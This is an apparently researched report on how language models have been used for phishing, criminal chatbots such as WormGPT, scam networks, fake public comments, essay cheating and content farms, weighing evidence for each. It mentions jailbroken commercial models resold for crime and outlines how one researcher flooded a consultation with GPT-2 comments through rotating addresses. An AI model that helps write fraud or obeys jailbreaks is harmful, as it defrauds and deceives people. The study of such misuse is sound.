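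In the team's published example, GPT-3's task was to persuade a cybersecurity specialist to fill in a form for the human resources department. It made up a privacy assessment and a realistic web link, cited Singapore's data-protection law, set a deadline in 2018 and blanked out its own email address. At OpenAI's price, an email of that length cost two or three cents.

The team then ran three authorised phishing exercises. In the first stage of each, it sent one mass email written by GPT-3 and another written by people, both to the same number of targets (25, 117 and 10 in the three exercises). The second stage was spear phishing, or phishing tailored to one person, and aimed to collect passwords from people who had fallen for the first email. The team used only the AI method in this stage, on 5, 10 and 2 targets, because the human emails had done poorly in the first. If everyone who clicked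 on the first AI email went on to the second stage, 17 of 152 people (11%) clicked. Lim and colleagues concluded that the AI method worked better than the manual one and saved time.

The test was so small that one extra click in the third exercise would have changed the result by ten percentage points. The team thought the AI method did best at spear phishing, but had no human emails to compare at that stage. Even in the first stage, people had edited the AI emails and a second program had supplied the advice on personality, so the result does not measure GPT-3's writing alone. Browsers also flagged the website that the AI's spear-phishing emails linked to, which worked against the AI.

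*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), a study of phishing inside a large organisation, found the opposite. Its participants had to judge whether emails were genuine, and they fell for human-written ones more often than for GPT-3's. People looking for fakes read more suspiciously than people going through their inbox, so the Singapore exercises were closer to real phishing, but they were too small to settle whether GPT-3 wrote more convincing phishing emails than a person. Both experiments put phishing with GPT-3 at the second level of evidence, demonstrated by researchers.

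Lim and colleagues thought OpenAI controlled access to GPT-3 well. They were more worried about other providers, some of which gave anyone instant access without checking an email address. A criminal could also avoid providers altogether by downloading an open model.

### WormGPT

In June 2023, a seller on HackForums, an English-language forum for trading hacking tools, offered a chatbot called WormGPT for "all sorts of illegal stuff". Krebs on Security (2023), the journalist Brian Krebs's blog, traced it to a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer who had earlier sold data-stealing software. The programmer told Krebs that WormGPT had run since its launch on GPT-J, a model EleutherAI published in 2021. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* reported that he had trained the model further on malware code, phishing templates and compromised business emails. In 2019, OpenAI had worried that somebody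 would use GPT-2's weights to retrain that model for misuse in this way.

Tom's Hardware's *WormGPT Might Become Hackers' New Best Imaginary Friend* gave WormGPT's price as 60 euros a month or 550 a year, and Krebs found licences at up to 5,000 euros. SlashNext, a security firm with a commercial interest in the threat, asked WormGPT for an email that would trick an employee into paying a fake invoice, and called the result "remarkably persuasive". But the seller told Krebs that WormGPT was no different from other uncensored AI, or from ChatGPT with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a chatbot to break its rules.

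He also said that roughly 200 customers had paid. At the lowest monthly price, they would have brought in about 12,000 euros a month, which is little for a service that received news coverage around the world. Krebs reported that customers were trying to produce ransomware and phishing scams with WormGPT. There seems to be no published case of anyone losing money to an email written with it. The evidence therefore falls just short of the third level, real use against unsuspecting people, although some customers probably did use it that way without anyone noticing.

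The publicity ended the service. The seller said he had begun to block subjects such as ransomware and financial crime, but he still promised customers on a more serious crime forum that WormGPT would write malware most antivirus programs would miss. According to the security company SOCRadar, he shut it down on 8 August 2023, the day Krebs's article appeared. The next day somebody advertised a replacement called Evil-GPT for ten dollars.

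Later sellers reused the name WormGPT without training a model of their own. The Decoder's *Cybercriminals are upgrading WormGPT with new AI models* described two such products. One sent customers' requests to Grok, the commercial model from Elon Musk's company xAI, with a jailbreak attached, and the other ran on Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral. Stronger general models therefore soon replaced GPT-J, even in chatbots sold for crime.

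### How much malicious email is machine-written

The sale of a tool does not show how many criminals use it. To study use, researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago analyzed hundreds of thousands of unsolicited or malicious emails with Barracuda, the email security company that had detected them between February 2022 and April 2025.

Nobody can be certain whether a person or a model wrote a given email. For *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), Barracuda's researchers assumed that people had written every email sent before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Any of those emails that a detector flagged was therefore a false positive, and the researchers used the false-positive rate to judge results for later emails. They also tested the detectors on emails they had generated with language models. All three detection methods showed a steady rise in emails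 flagged as AI-generated after ChatGPT appeared, and the main figures come from the most precise method.

By a conservative estimate, models had written at least 51% of the spam by April 2025, but only about 14% of business email compromise messages. In this kind of fraud, the sender typically asks a senior employee, such as the finance chief, to transfer money. Over the previous year, the machine-written share had grown slowly for these messages and much faster for spam. A likely reason is that a spammer needs thousands of versions of the same message, while a fraudster writing to one finance chief needs only a few sentences and has to get the details right, so a model saves him little work.

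The study provides weaker evidence about GPT-3 because it counted every email sent before November 2022 as human-written, so GPT-3 spam from the summer of 2022 would appear in its data as a false alarm. OpenAI had caught spammers using its GPT-3 service to promote dubious medical products. But anyone in a supported country could sign up for GPT-3 during the nine months of data before ChatGPT, and a large wave of GPT-3 spam would probably have given the detectors a suspiciously high rate of false alarms. Spam reached the fourth level of evidence, common use, only with later models, and models were writing most spam about six years after OpenAI's warning.

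### Why a rising share need not mean more victims

Suppose a spammer sends a million emails and 20 people pay. He then has a model rewrite the text and sends another million. The machine-written share of his spam has risen from 0% to 100%, but he will get more victims only if more emails get past the filters or more readers believe them. We also can't tell from this share whether the total amount of spam went up.

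In the Columbia study, machine-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes than human ones, which would help criminals who are not native English speakers. Some were reworded versions of the same message, apparently to test which wording got past filters and drew more clicks. The machine-written emails were no more urgent in tone, although scammers usually use urgency to rush victims into mistakes. Wei Hao, the study's lead author, told TechRepublic in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* that attackers were mainly using AI to evade spam filters and reduce errors.

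The sample is also limited to emails that Barracuda had detected, and emails that a filter stops don't defraud anyone. But if models help attackers get past filters, the emails missing from the sample, which are the ones that reach people, would be machine-written more often than those in it.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* reports a field experiment with 7,700 participants. Starting from each participant's email address, researchers searched the web for information about that person and had a model write an email to match. These emails had almost three times the click rate of generic phishing emails, according to the paper. BIFOLD, a Berlin institute that took part, gives the factor as 2.4 in its summary, *AI Goes Phishing*. The gain was the same whether people or models had written the generic emails. It therefore came from the personal details,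 and having a model write generic emails gained little.

Personalized phishing used to require someone to look up details about each target. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) tested a tool that automated this research, and it compiled an accurate profile of the target in 88% of cases. The fully automated emails got clicks from 54% of recipients, the same as emails by human experts, and human help raised the rate only to 56%. The paper estimated that automation could make large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable, but nobody has observed such a profit.

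The same paper tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, as a defence. It sorted 381 emails into suspicious and harmless with 97.25% accuracy and no false alarms. Only 18 of the emails were legitimate, though, so the test can't rule out a high false alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate mail, too much for any office to accept, would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 18.

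By 2026 there were signs that criminals had begun to vary their messages on a large scale. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reported that the security company Huntress saw 1,380% more device-code phishing in the first four months of 2026 than in the second half of 2025. In this kind of attack, the victim types a code into a genuine login page, which lets the attacker into the account. Huntress inferred that the attackers were using AI because no two messages were identical across hundreds of incidents. It also linked much of the increase to subscription services that rent out all the tools for such attacks, so AI-written text was one of several factors.

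### Scam networks

Language models are more useful to fraudsters who talk to their victims for weeks than to spammers, because these fraudsters have to write many replies, often in a language they do not speak. OpenAI divides such frauds into three stages: the "ping", which makes contact, the "zing", which excites or frightens the target, and the "sting", which takes the money. Its reports since 2025 describe fraudsters using ChatGPT in all three.

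In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned a network in Cambodia that translated and wrote messages for "pig butchering", in which a scammer courts a victim online before proposing a fake investment. The network often made contact by replying to posts about golf from American men in their forties who worked in medicine.

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes a more elaborate scheme, also from Cambodia. Text messages invited Americans to join WhatsApp groups in which half a dozen accounts were chatting about their investments. One account played the expert, and the others played investors with varying degrees of confidence. The scammers wrote every part and translated the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block. A scam centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT for its fake investments and for office work such as schedules and dormitory assignments. Some of its staff asked the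 model about the penalties for online scams.

OpenAI reported the most automated operation, which it calls Date Bait, in February 2026. Paid advertisements for a dating service drew young Indonesian men to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot sent them to Telegram, where automated messages and people using ChatGPT carried on the conversation. A "mentor" then pressed them to pay for a series of tasks, each more expensive than the last. Daily reports from ChatGPT included a "kill" value for every target, the amount the scammers hoped to take at the end. OpenAI thought the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but its evidence came mainly from the scammers' own messages, which it could not verify.

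Another Cambodian operation in the same report, False Witness, targeted people who had already lost money to scams. It posed as law firms that could recover the money, produced a fake New York State Bar Association membership card, and asked for upfront fees. Its staff used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages to and from their targets. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated firms warned the public.

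Some of the fake job adverts in these reports target the public, while others recruit people to run the scams. An operation that OpenAI named Wrong Number sent text messages offering high returns for little work, a common first step in frauds in which the victim must pay to collect the earnings. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in or near Poipet, a Cambodian town known for scam compounds, that generated adverts for "chatter" jobs with free flights, accommodation and visas. Its users also kept records of workers' debts and fines, and some discussed escape attempts. OpenAI could not establish what had happened to any individual, but the pattern fits other reports of gangs that lure people with job offers and then force them to run scams.

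Fraudsters also pose as job applicants. In June 2025 OpenAI reported on people whose methods resembled those of North Korean schemes to place IT workers in foreign companies. They used ChatGPT to produce tailored résumés in bulk, answer interview questions and find out how to make a company laptop appear to be in the right country.

According to OpenAI, most of these groups added AI to frauds they already knew how to run, and most of their requests were for simple tasks such as translation. OpenAI also thought that a scam's success depended heavily on how it reached its targets, however much AI it used, and paid advertisements seem to have been important in Date Bait. Translation probably lets gangs defraud people in countries where they could not have worked before, but nobody has measured how many extra victims this has produced.

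OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to commit them. The estimate reflects well on the company's own product, and it can include only the scammers OpenAI recognises.

### Losses attributed to AI

In April 2026 the FBI published its first official US count of complaints involving AI, in its annual report on internet crime. According to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, there were 22,364 such complaints in 2025, with losses of nearly $893 million. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) puts losses from all internet crime at $20.877 billion, from more than a million complaints. AI was therefore involved in about 2% of the complaints and 4% of the losses.

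Total losses rose by 26% in a year, or about $4.3 billion. Even if none of the $893 million in AI-linked losses would have happened without AI, they would account for only about a fifth of that rise.

According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, the FBI counted complaints that referenced AI, so the figure may include cloned voices and faked video as well as writing. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of it, about 7% of the $8.6 billion that Americans lost to such scams. The FBI said its count might be too low, and victims can report only the AI use they notice. Some complaints may also mention AI for another reason, for instance because the swindler was selling shares in a fake AI company.

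The totals are also too low because many victims never report their losses. Straight Arrow News' *Can law enforcement catch up to AI scams?* makes this point about figures from both the FBI and the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, which recorded about $16 billion in losses in 2025.

The FBI received 191,561 complaints about phishing and spoofing, in which a sender fakes a trusted identity, more than about any other crime. They are not among the FBI's ten costliest crimes, so victims reported losing less to them than the $282 million lost to the tenth. Some of the damage is counted under other crimes, because a criminal can use a stolen password for a different fraud. Business email compromise cost $3 billion, and the Columbia study found far less machine-written text there than in spam.

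## Student essays, official comments and mass-produced web pages

When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, its list of possible misuses included abuse of legal and governmental processes and fraudulent academic essays, which drew far less attention than fake news or phishing. Seven months earlier, a student had flooded an official consultation with comments written by GPT-2. Apart from students who cheat on essays, OpenAI did not list people who mean no harm but use a model to save time or earn a little money, and leave others to deal with the text. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, later judged that low-grade content made for money had been the most disruptive result.

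### Comments to government

Before an American federal agency adopts a rule, it must invite public comments. The agency does not count them as votes, but it must consider every relevant one and explain its decision. Large numbers of plausible fake comments therefore take up officials' time, and an invented personal story can enter the record as evidence.

People faked comments on a huge scale before language models could help. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers may not favour or block particular websites. Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* reports that later analysis found fewer than 4% were likely to be unique and authentic. Programs had produced most of the others by swapping synonyms in a template. A sentence with eight parts and three wordings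 for each has 3⁸ = 6,561 versions, but they all have the same structure, which is how analysts found them afterwards.

Max Weiss, a 21-year-old Harvard student, wanted to know whether an agency could spot fake comments that didn't follow a template. While studying how advocacy groups influence legislation, he had learned how much they value comment periods, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020). He picked a consultation on Idaho's request to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

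Weiss downloaded 18,896 comments from 21 earlier consultations on similar plans in other states, and replaced the names of states, cities and governors with Idaho's. He then fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2 on them, using another programmer's free, published code. The model generated 179,034 comments. Weiss read 2,082 of these and kept 1,001 that were coherent and relevant. Some made legal or budgetary arguments, and others described invented lives, such as that of a social worker with more than 35 years' experience in Idaho. A program on an old laptop submitted the comments one at a time through the comment form, waiting a random time between them.

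The agency's website accepted all 1,001 comments between 26 and 30 October 2019, and they made up 55.3% of the 1,810 comments in the consultation. The site began to block the laptop's address after 897 comments, so the program sent the rest through computers in Seattle and Frankfurt. Weiss put the cost at under $100. On 4 November, the first working day after the consultation closed, he told the agency what he had done and withdrew every comment.

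The next day OpenAI published the full GPT-2 and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Weiss's experiment doesn't contradict that, because he was a researcher who undid his work, so it belongs to the second level of evidence, demonstrated by researchers. But it shows that OpenAI could learn little from watching forums. Using the version of GPT-2 that OpenAI considered the least risky, one person had submitted more comments to a federal consultation than the public did, and he didn't need to discuss it on any forum first.

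Weiss also tested whether people could recognise the bot's comments. He recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and kept the 108 who passed a qualifying round with obvious fakes. Each judged 20 comments drawn from a pool of 50 by the bot and 50 by people. They were right 49.63% of the time, about the same as guessing. They took 69% of the bot's comments for human, and 67% of the human ones. Some of the real comments looked suspicious because the senders had left in the instruction "[Insert Comment Here]".

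This result makes GPT-2 look better than it was, since Weiss had thrown away more than half of the comments he read. At ten seconds a comment, reading 2,082 takes almost six hours, and getting a million good ones would take about 5,800 hours. Weiss thought software could select comments by checking for key terms and grammar, but he did not try it. His judges also spent only 13.5 seconds on each comment, while an official would have more time and could check where the comments came from.

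The agency later said it had added safeguards in response, according to Wisconsin Watch (2023). Others disagreed about what would come next. Schneier on Security's *Grassroots Bot Campaigns Are Coming* (2021) warned that GPT-3 made it trivially easy to write large numbers of personalised comments. Febrizio (2023), writing for a regulation research centre at George Washington University, thought existing safeguards made ChatGPT unlikely to cause new kinds of problems.

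#### What happened in real consultations

The largest recent case involved no writing. In October 2023 the British government consulted the public on youth vaping and a "smokefree generation". The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports that the health department classified 90,835 of the 118,756 responses (76%) as coming from bots. Excluding them changed the result from 81.3% opposed to restrictions on disposable vapes to 79.6% in favour. The department excluded them, and the ban on disposable vapes went ahead.

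The Guardian described this as an attempt to use AI. But Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) points out that every flagged response consisted only of ticked boxes, and that the study did not say what technology had sent them. There was therefore no text for a language model to write. The department identified the bots because many responses were duplicates from a few internet addresses, and because they did not follow the route a person filling in the form would take. The researchers could not independently check that classification or say who was responsible.

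In Southern California, mass-produced comments did influence a decision, but it is unclear whether AI wrote them. In June 2025 the board of the region's air pollution authority voted 7–5 against charging fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Its staff had estimated that the plan would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. The authority usually receives a handful of comments on an item, but it received more than 20,000 against this plan through CiviClick, a company in Washington that sells what it calls AI-powered advocacy. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, attributes the comments to AI in its headline, but reports that nobody outside the campaign knew how it had used AI.

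CiviClick's chief executive said that the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region. If so, about 4% of them sent a message, which is not implausible. But the authority's staff were suspicious and contacted about 175 of the senders to ask whether they had sent the messages, according to Planning Magazine. Only five answered, and three said they had not. Even if those five were typical, with so few replies the share of unauthorised messages could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The authority did not conclude that AI had written the messages. Campaigners have since asked Californian prosecutors to investigate, and CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General* (2026) reports similar allegations against CiviClick in disputes over gas projects in North Carolina.

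The senders' consent matters most here. A resident who approves a letter drafted by a model has used a writing assistant, but sending a letter in the name of someone who has never heard of it is impersonation, even if a person wrote every word.

The effect on the vote is uncertain too. People inside the authority thought the messages had almost certainly influenced the board. But a federal prosecutor had also threatened a legal challenge, and almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, according to the consultant who ran the campaign. Officials in Ohio and elsewhere have also complained of seemingly fake comments opposing renewable energy, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026). Readers can rarely tell from a comment whether it was written by a person, copied from a template or generated by a model.

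Until September 2026, people could exaggerate public support for a position even more easily through the comment form on Regulations.gov, the website most federal agencies use. Anyone who attached a file could state how many people the comment represented, up to 999,999. Marcum and Haddad (2026) tested this in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, and the public count for one consultation rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on another proposal that had received about 164,000. On 4 September, the agency that runs the site removed the question about how many people a comment represented.

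People do fake public support in official consultations, but nobody has shown that a language model wrote the fake comments in these cases. Inflating the number of comments doesn't take convincing prose. A model helps people who want officials to read the comments and believe them, and a careful campaign of that sort would be the hardest to detect.

### Essays

There is little evidence of essay cheating from GPT-3's first years. The technology blog Fanatical Futurist (2020) mentions an anonymous American college student who got top grades with machine-written schoolwork, but the story cannot be checked. Few students could have used GPT-3 then, because OpenAI had a waiting list for access.

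That changed with the release of ChatGPT in late November 2022. In March 2023 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton researchers who later examined election deepfakes, published *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, an essay about the leak of a Meta language model. Their list of misuses that everybody already knew about began with students cheating on homework. They gave no figures, but their matter-of-fact tone suggests that within about three months essay cheating had reached at least the third level of evidence (real use on an unsuspecting reader) and probably the fourth (common use).

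Language models are better suited to writing student essays than propaganda, because a teacher has to read whatever a student hands in, while a propagandist has to find readers. The student also needs only one text and can correct its mistakes before submitting it. Students could already pay somebody to write for them, but that meant trusting another person, and the model made it possible for students with no money to get an essay written.

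A controlled service offers little protection against student cheating. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that OpenAI could train ChatGPT to refuse to write misinformation but could not stop students from using it for essays. A student who wants to cheat and a teacher who wants a sample answer may type the same request.

Catching the result is also hard. Kapoor and Narayanan thought detectors of machine-written text worked fairly well on large collections but were not highly accurate on single texts. Suppose a school collects 1,000 essays, 200 of them machine-written, and its detector catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of the honest ones. It flags 180 machine-written essays and 16 honest ones, 196 in all. The school can estimate the true share from the flagged share if it knows the detector's error rates:

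true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

In this example, the formula gives (0.196 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.20, which is the correct rate. But 16 students still face a false accusation, and the school can't use the formula to identify them. A survey can therefore measure cheating accurately with a detector that a teacher shouldn't rely on to punish anyone.

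### Web pages

In 2020 Liam Porr published a self-help blog written by GPT-3, an early test of whether the model could fill a website. After two weeks he counted more than 26,000 visitors and about 60 subscribers, and he wrote in a post excerpted by REDEF that "only ONE PERSON" had noticed that GPT-3 wrote it. Much of the press took this as proof that GPT-3 had fooled thousands of people.

TechTalks' *An AI-written blog highlights bad human judgment on GPT-3* (2020) looked at the numbers more carefully. Visits measure clicks on titles, which Porr had written himself. The post that reached the top of Hacker News drew 22 comment threads, but only one endorsed the article's points. Most commenters discussed their own trouble being productive. Some guessed that GPT-3 had written the post, and other users downvoted at least one of them. The blog's other posts were visibly worse, and few people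 shared them. One began with the difficulty of writing new posts, turned to a friend's account of Marine boot camp, and later described the author's own time there.

TechTalks also suspected that Porr had written more than he admitted, since one post referred to the blog's own history, which GPT-3 had no access to. That is weak evidence, because a model trained on many blogs could easily generate such a line. Porr conceded that the writing was repetitive and sometimes illogical. He had chosen self-help because the subject needs emotion more than reasoning.

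The experiment is better evidence about cost than about deception. Orbific's *GPT-3 and the future of writing* quotes Porr's estimate that he could write five titles and introductions in an hour and leave the rest to GPT-3. At OpenAI's price, a 1,000-word article would have cost about nine cents, or 90 cents if chosen from ten drafts. To earn money from advertisements, a page only has to appear in a search and attract clicks, as Porr's titles did, even if readers don't admire the article.

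Other people quickly reached the same conclusion once they had ChatGPT, as Kapoor and Narayanan's list from March 2023 shows. Search engines were getting machine-written spam, bot-generated submissions had overrun a question-and-answer site and a science-fiction magazine, and the technology news site CNET had published investment advice full of errors. From September 2023, the operators of the Russian propaganda site DCWeekly similarly used a language model to fill the space around the few stories they cared about.

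Counting machine-written pages can exaggerate their importance. If a content farm published 1,000 machine-written articles a day with ten readers each, and a newspaper published 100 human-written articles with 10,000 readers each, the machine-written articles would make up 91% of the total but get only 1% of the visits. Any estimate also depends on how often the detector mistakes human writing for machine writing. Researchers can measure this on pages from before 2020, when almost no one was publishing machine-written articles of this kind.

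### Malicious use and cheap use

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguished malicious use, which is meant to harm the recipient, from non-malicious misuse, in which "someone is just trying to save time or make a buck". They wrote that they knew of many non-malicious cases but, apart from a research study, no documented malicious ones, even though open models such as GPT-J had been available for years.

OpenAI had reported a year earlier that it had stopped customers from using GPT-3 for spam about dubious medical products. That case also shows a weakness in the distinction, because a spammer selling useless pills wants to make money, as does nearly every fraudster. Since a profit motive doesn't separate harmful uses from harmless ones, it makes more sense to ask whether the user's gain depends on the reader's loss. It does for the pill seller, but not for a manager who has a model draft a report.

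Their colleague Matt Salganik pointed out that one type of misuse may be easier to see. Teachers and magazine editors notice machine-written text because people submit it to them, while a competent propagandist tries to stay hidden. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this unlikely to explain the gap, since detectors work well enough on text in bulk and evading them might cost more than writing by hand. The fox8 bots on Twitter partly support Salganik's point. Researchers found them through chatbot refusals that the operators had forgotten to delete, and detectors then failed to tell the accounts from human ones.

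Kapoor and Narayanan also wrote that people should rethink the risk if reports of malicious use stayed conspicuously absent for the next few months. Reports did appear in 2023, when WormGPT went on sale in June and the study of the fox8 network came out. These cases were small compared with the number of students who had access to ChatGPT, but they were clearly malicious.

Whether low-effort uses should count in judging the warnings depends on the warning. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 out of concern about malicious use, but it hadn't predicted use for homework, so homework doesn't prove it right. Essays do count in favour of the 2020 list, which named them, although the wave came with ChatGPT and not with the GPT-3 service that the list accompanied. Search spam partly matches the 2019 warnings, since Solaiman and colleagues mentioned tools for web spam that year. CNET's bad investment advice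 matches none of the warnings, because the company published it under its own name and the problem was errors that an editor should have caught.

Low-effort misuse should still be counted, because it harms people who did not choose it. The magazine's editors had to sort real stories from generated ones, and honest students compete for grades with those who cheat. Keeping the weights private, as OpenAI tried in 2019, does not stop a student or a content farm from using a service that is open to everyone, so schools, editors and search engines have had to do most of the work of limiting the damage.

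## Why most of the misuse came later than warned

Most of the misuse on record dates from after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. By then anyone had been able to download the full GPT-2 for three years and GPT-J for 17 months, and people in supported countries had been able to sign up for GPT-3 for a year. Five things could explain the delay. The text may have needed too much editing. The models may have been too awkward for people without technical skill. Writing may never have been a major expense in fraud or propaganda. OpenAI's controls may have kept wrongdoers out. Or people may have misused the models all along without anyone noticing.

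More than one of these can be true. But whatever explains the timing must have changed at about the right moment, so the order of events matters:

| Date | What became available | Documented misuse that followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Full GPT-2, free to download | Sexual stories in the game AI Dungeon, but no known criminal spam or propaganda |
| June 2020 | GPT-3, through a waiting list | A bot on Reddit (October 2020), medical spam and racist roleplay (by March 2022) |
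| June 2021 | GPT-J, free to download | GPT-4chan (June 2022), the criminal chatbot WormGPT (June 2023) |
| November 2021 | GPT-3, without a waiting list | No published surge |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | Essays and search spam within about three months, the fox8 network within five, a steady rise in machine-written email spam |

### Text that needed an editor

OpenAI's explanation in 2019 and 2020 was that the models were too unreliable. A person had to read everything before using it, so a spammer or propagandist would save little time. Whether that is right depends on how much faster people read than write, and on how many drafts they have to throw away.

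*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimated the cost of writing short social media posts by hand. The cost per post is the writer's hourly wage divided by the number of posts written in an hour. Musser took both figures mainly from press reports about Russian troll operations, including one by a reporter who was offered a job at an operation that expected 200 comments per shift. Wages ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour, and output ranged from 5 to 25 posts an hour. The average cost over all combinations of wage and output was 44 cents a post.

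When a model writes the drafts and a person checks them, the cost is:

cost per usable post = (wage ÷ drafts checked per hour + cost of running the model per draft) ÷ share of drafts that are usable

Take the middle of each of Musser's ranges. A worker who earns $5.47 an hour and writes 15 posts an hour costs 36.5 cents a post. The same worker checks drafts six times as fast, or 90 an hour, which comes to 6.1 cents each. Running the model adds about 1 cent, so each draft costs 7.1 cents whether or not it is any good. The more drafts fail, the more of them the propagandist pays for:

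| Share of drafts that fail | Drafts checked per usable post | Cost per usable post |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 7.1 cents |
| 25% | 1.3 | 9.4 cents |
| 50% | 2 | 14.2 cents |
| 75% | 4 | 28.3 cents |
| 80% | 5 | 35.4 cents |
| 90% | 10 | 70.8 cents |

With these figures, the model no longer saves money once about 81% of its drafts fail. Musser also ran the calculation with 10,000 random combinations of values and got an average threshold of 75%, which is lower because slow checkers raise the cost more than fast ones reduce it. If checking a draft takes half as long as writing a post, the threshold falls to just under half. Checking speed is the least reliable figure, since Musser had to estimate it from studies of programmers who use AI to complete code.

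Even so, GPT-3 was probably well past the threshold. In the experiment on GPT-3's persuasiveness, 16 of its 18 propaganda articles argued the intended point, which Musser counted as a success rate of 89%. At OpenAI's 2020 price, a 40-token post would have cost a quarter of a cent to generate, which is within Musser's range. GPT-2 may have been good enough too. When Max Weiss used the smallest version to write comments for an official consultation, he kept 1,001 of the 2,082 he read, or 48%. Results were worse in the first Cornell study of GPT-2's news stories, for which the researchers generated 20 stories with each version and picked the three or four most readable, according to Solaiman and colleagues. If only those were usable, the failure rate was 80% to 85%, about where the savings disappear.

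The need for an editor therefore doesn't explain why propagandists ignored GPT-3, but it may better explain the delay among people working in a language they know badly. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues found that GPT-3's propaganda could be as persuasive as real propaganda under some conditions, if a person fluent in English edited the prompts or selected the output. A scam centre in Cambodia that needs a model because its staff write poor English may have no one who can do this. It then has to trust the model's text, which became reasonable only with later models.

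### Ease of use

In November 2019, Solaiman and colleagues predicted that a public service for producing synthetic text at scale would bring in less skilled wrongdoers. They thought somebody would eventually have reason to build one because GPT-2 needed so much supervision. They compared it to an app for making deepfakes and to LOIC, a program that lets people who know little about computers help knock a website offline. They called such a service a substantial threat but said it was hard to predict when it would arrive. They also expected easier tools to narrow the gap between amateurs and professionals without closing it.

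OpenAI opened such a service seven months later, with a waiting list and rules, but the wave of misuse did not follow. GPT-3 could still be hard to use well. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues gave the example of somebody who types "What is 15 times 37?" and expects a number. A model trained only to continue text may answer with another multiplication question, because a list of exam questions is just as plausible a continuation. Users could learn to phrase their requests to avoid this, but it took practice. According to the same report, as of 2022 no free online tool would generate any kind of text a user wanted, at scale and at the quality of the best models.

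Ease of use seems to have mattered earlier with fake pictures, too. Photorealistic faces of people who don't exist became common in influence operations after a website began offering them to anyone who opened the page. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues thought it quite possible that propagandists would otherwise have used such faces less, or not at all. Musser noted that analysts predicted in 2018 that Russia would use deepfake video heavily against the West, but it remained a minor part of Russian operations for years. Musser inferred that ease of use may matter more to propagandists than capability, and that they may choose an easy tool even when a harder one would be cheaper.

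Ease of use was not enough on its own, though. In 2019, two websites, Talk to Transformer and Write with Transformer, let anyone type an opening and have GPT-2 continue it, but no known wave of spam followed. GPT-2 wrote poorly, and GPT-3 wrote well but was awkward to use. ChatGPT wrote well and answered plain requests, and misuse became common within months. The timing fits the combination of good writing and ease of use better than either alone.

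Some cases suggest that ease of use mattered a good deal. The best-documented early abuses of GPT-2 and GPT-3, in AI Dungeon and by the Reddit bot, came through products that somebody else had made simple. WormGPT went on sale two years after EleutherAI published GPT-J, the model it ran on. GPT-J had not improved in the meantime, but ChatGPT had shown criminals what a chatbot could do, and there was now a market for one without rules. Because ChatGPT was also free and famous, and required no knowledge of programming, the dates cannot show which of these factors mattered most.

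### What else a campaign has to pay for

A few days after Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that cheaper writing would make little difference. They agreed with the philosopher Seth Lazar that the cost of producing lies does not limit influence operations. They thought spam might be similar, because the hard part for spammers is finding the tiny fraction of people who will fall for the scam.

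For spam, Kapoor and Narayanan relied on a paper by Cormac Herley, who claimed that Nigerian scammers make their emails implausible on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply and the scammers waste no time on anyone else. If so, better prose would hurt them. Jenna Burrell, who had spent years on field research, objected that Herley had relied on thought experiments. She said he assumed that scammers had no need to mention Nigeria because they could easily collect money through another country, when moving the money is difficult. His theory also implied that the stories should have become less plausible over time, but they became more plausible. Kapoor and Narayanan added her objections to their essay and called them a compelling reason not to rely on Herley.

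Later evidence on spam supports Burrell. Researchers at Columbia University and their partners found that attackers used language models to polish their emails, which they would not do if bad writing helped them. This weakens the argument about spam, although cutting the cost of writing may still add little to a spammer's profits.

The argument holds up better for propaganda, and it fits Musser's figures. Writing 100,000 posts by hand costs about $36,500, and using a model whose drafts fail a quarter of the time cuts that to $9,400. That saves 74%, but only about $27,000. One press estimate put the 2014 budget of Russia's Internet Research Agency at $10 million, so the saving would be about 0.3% of it. Savings reach the millions only in huge campaigns. Musser estimated an average saving of $3 million for 10 million posts, and only Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey exceeded that number of posts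 in the data on state-linked accounts that Twitter had published by the end of 2021. Musser also noted that running a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts.

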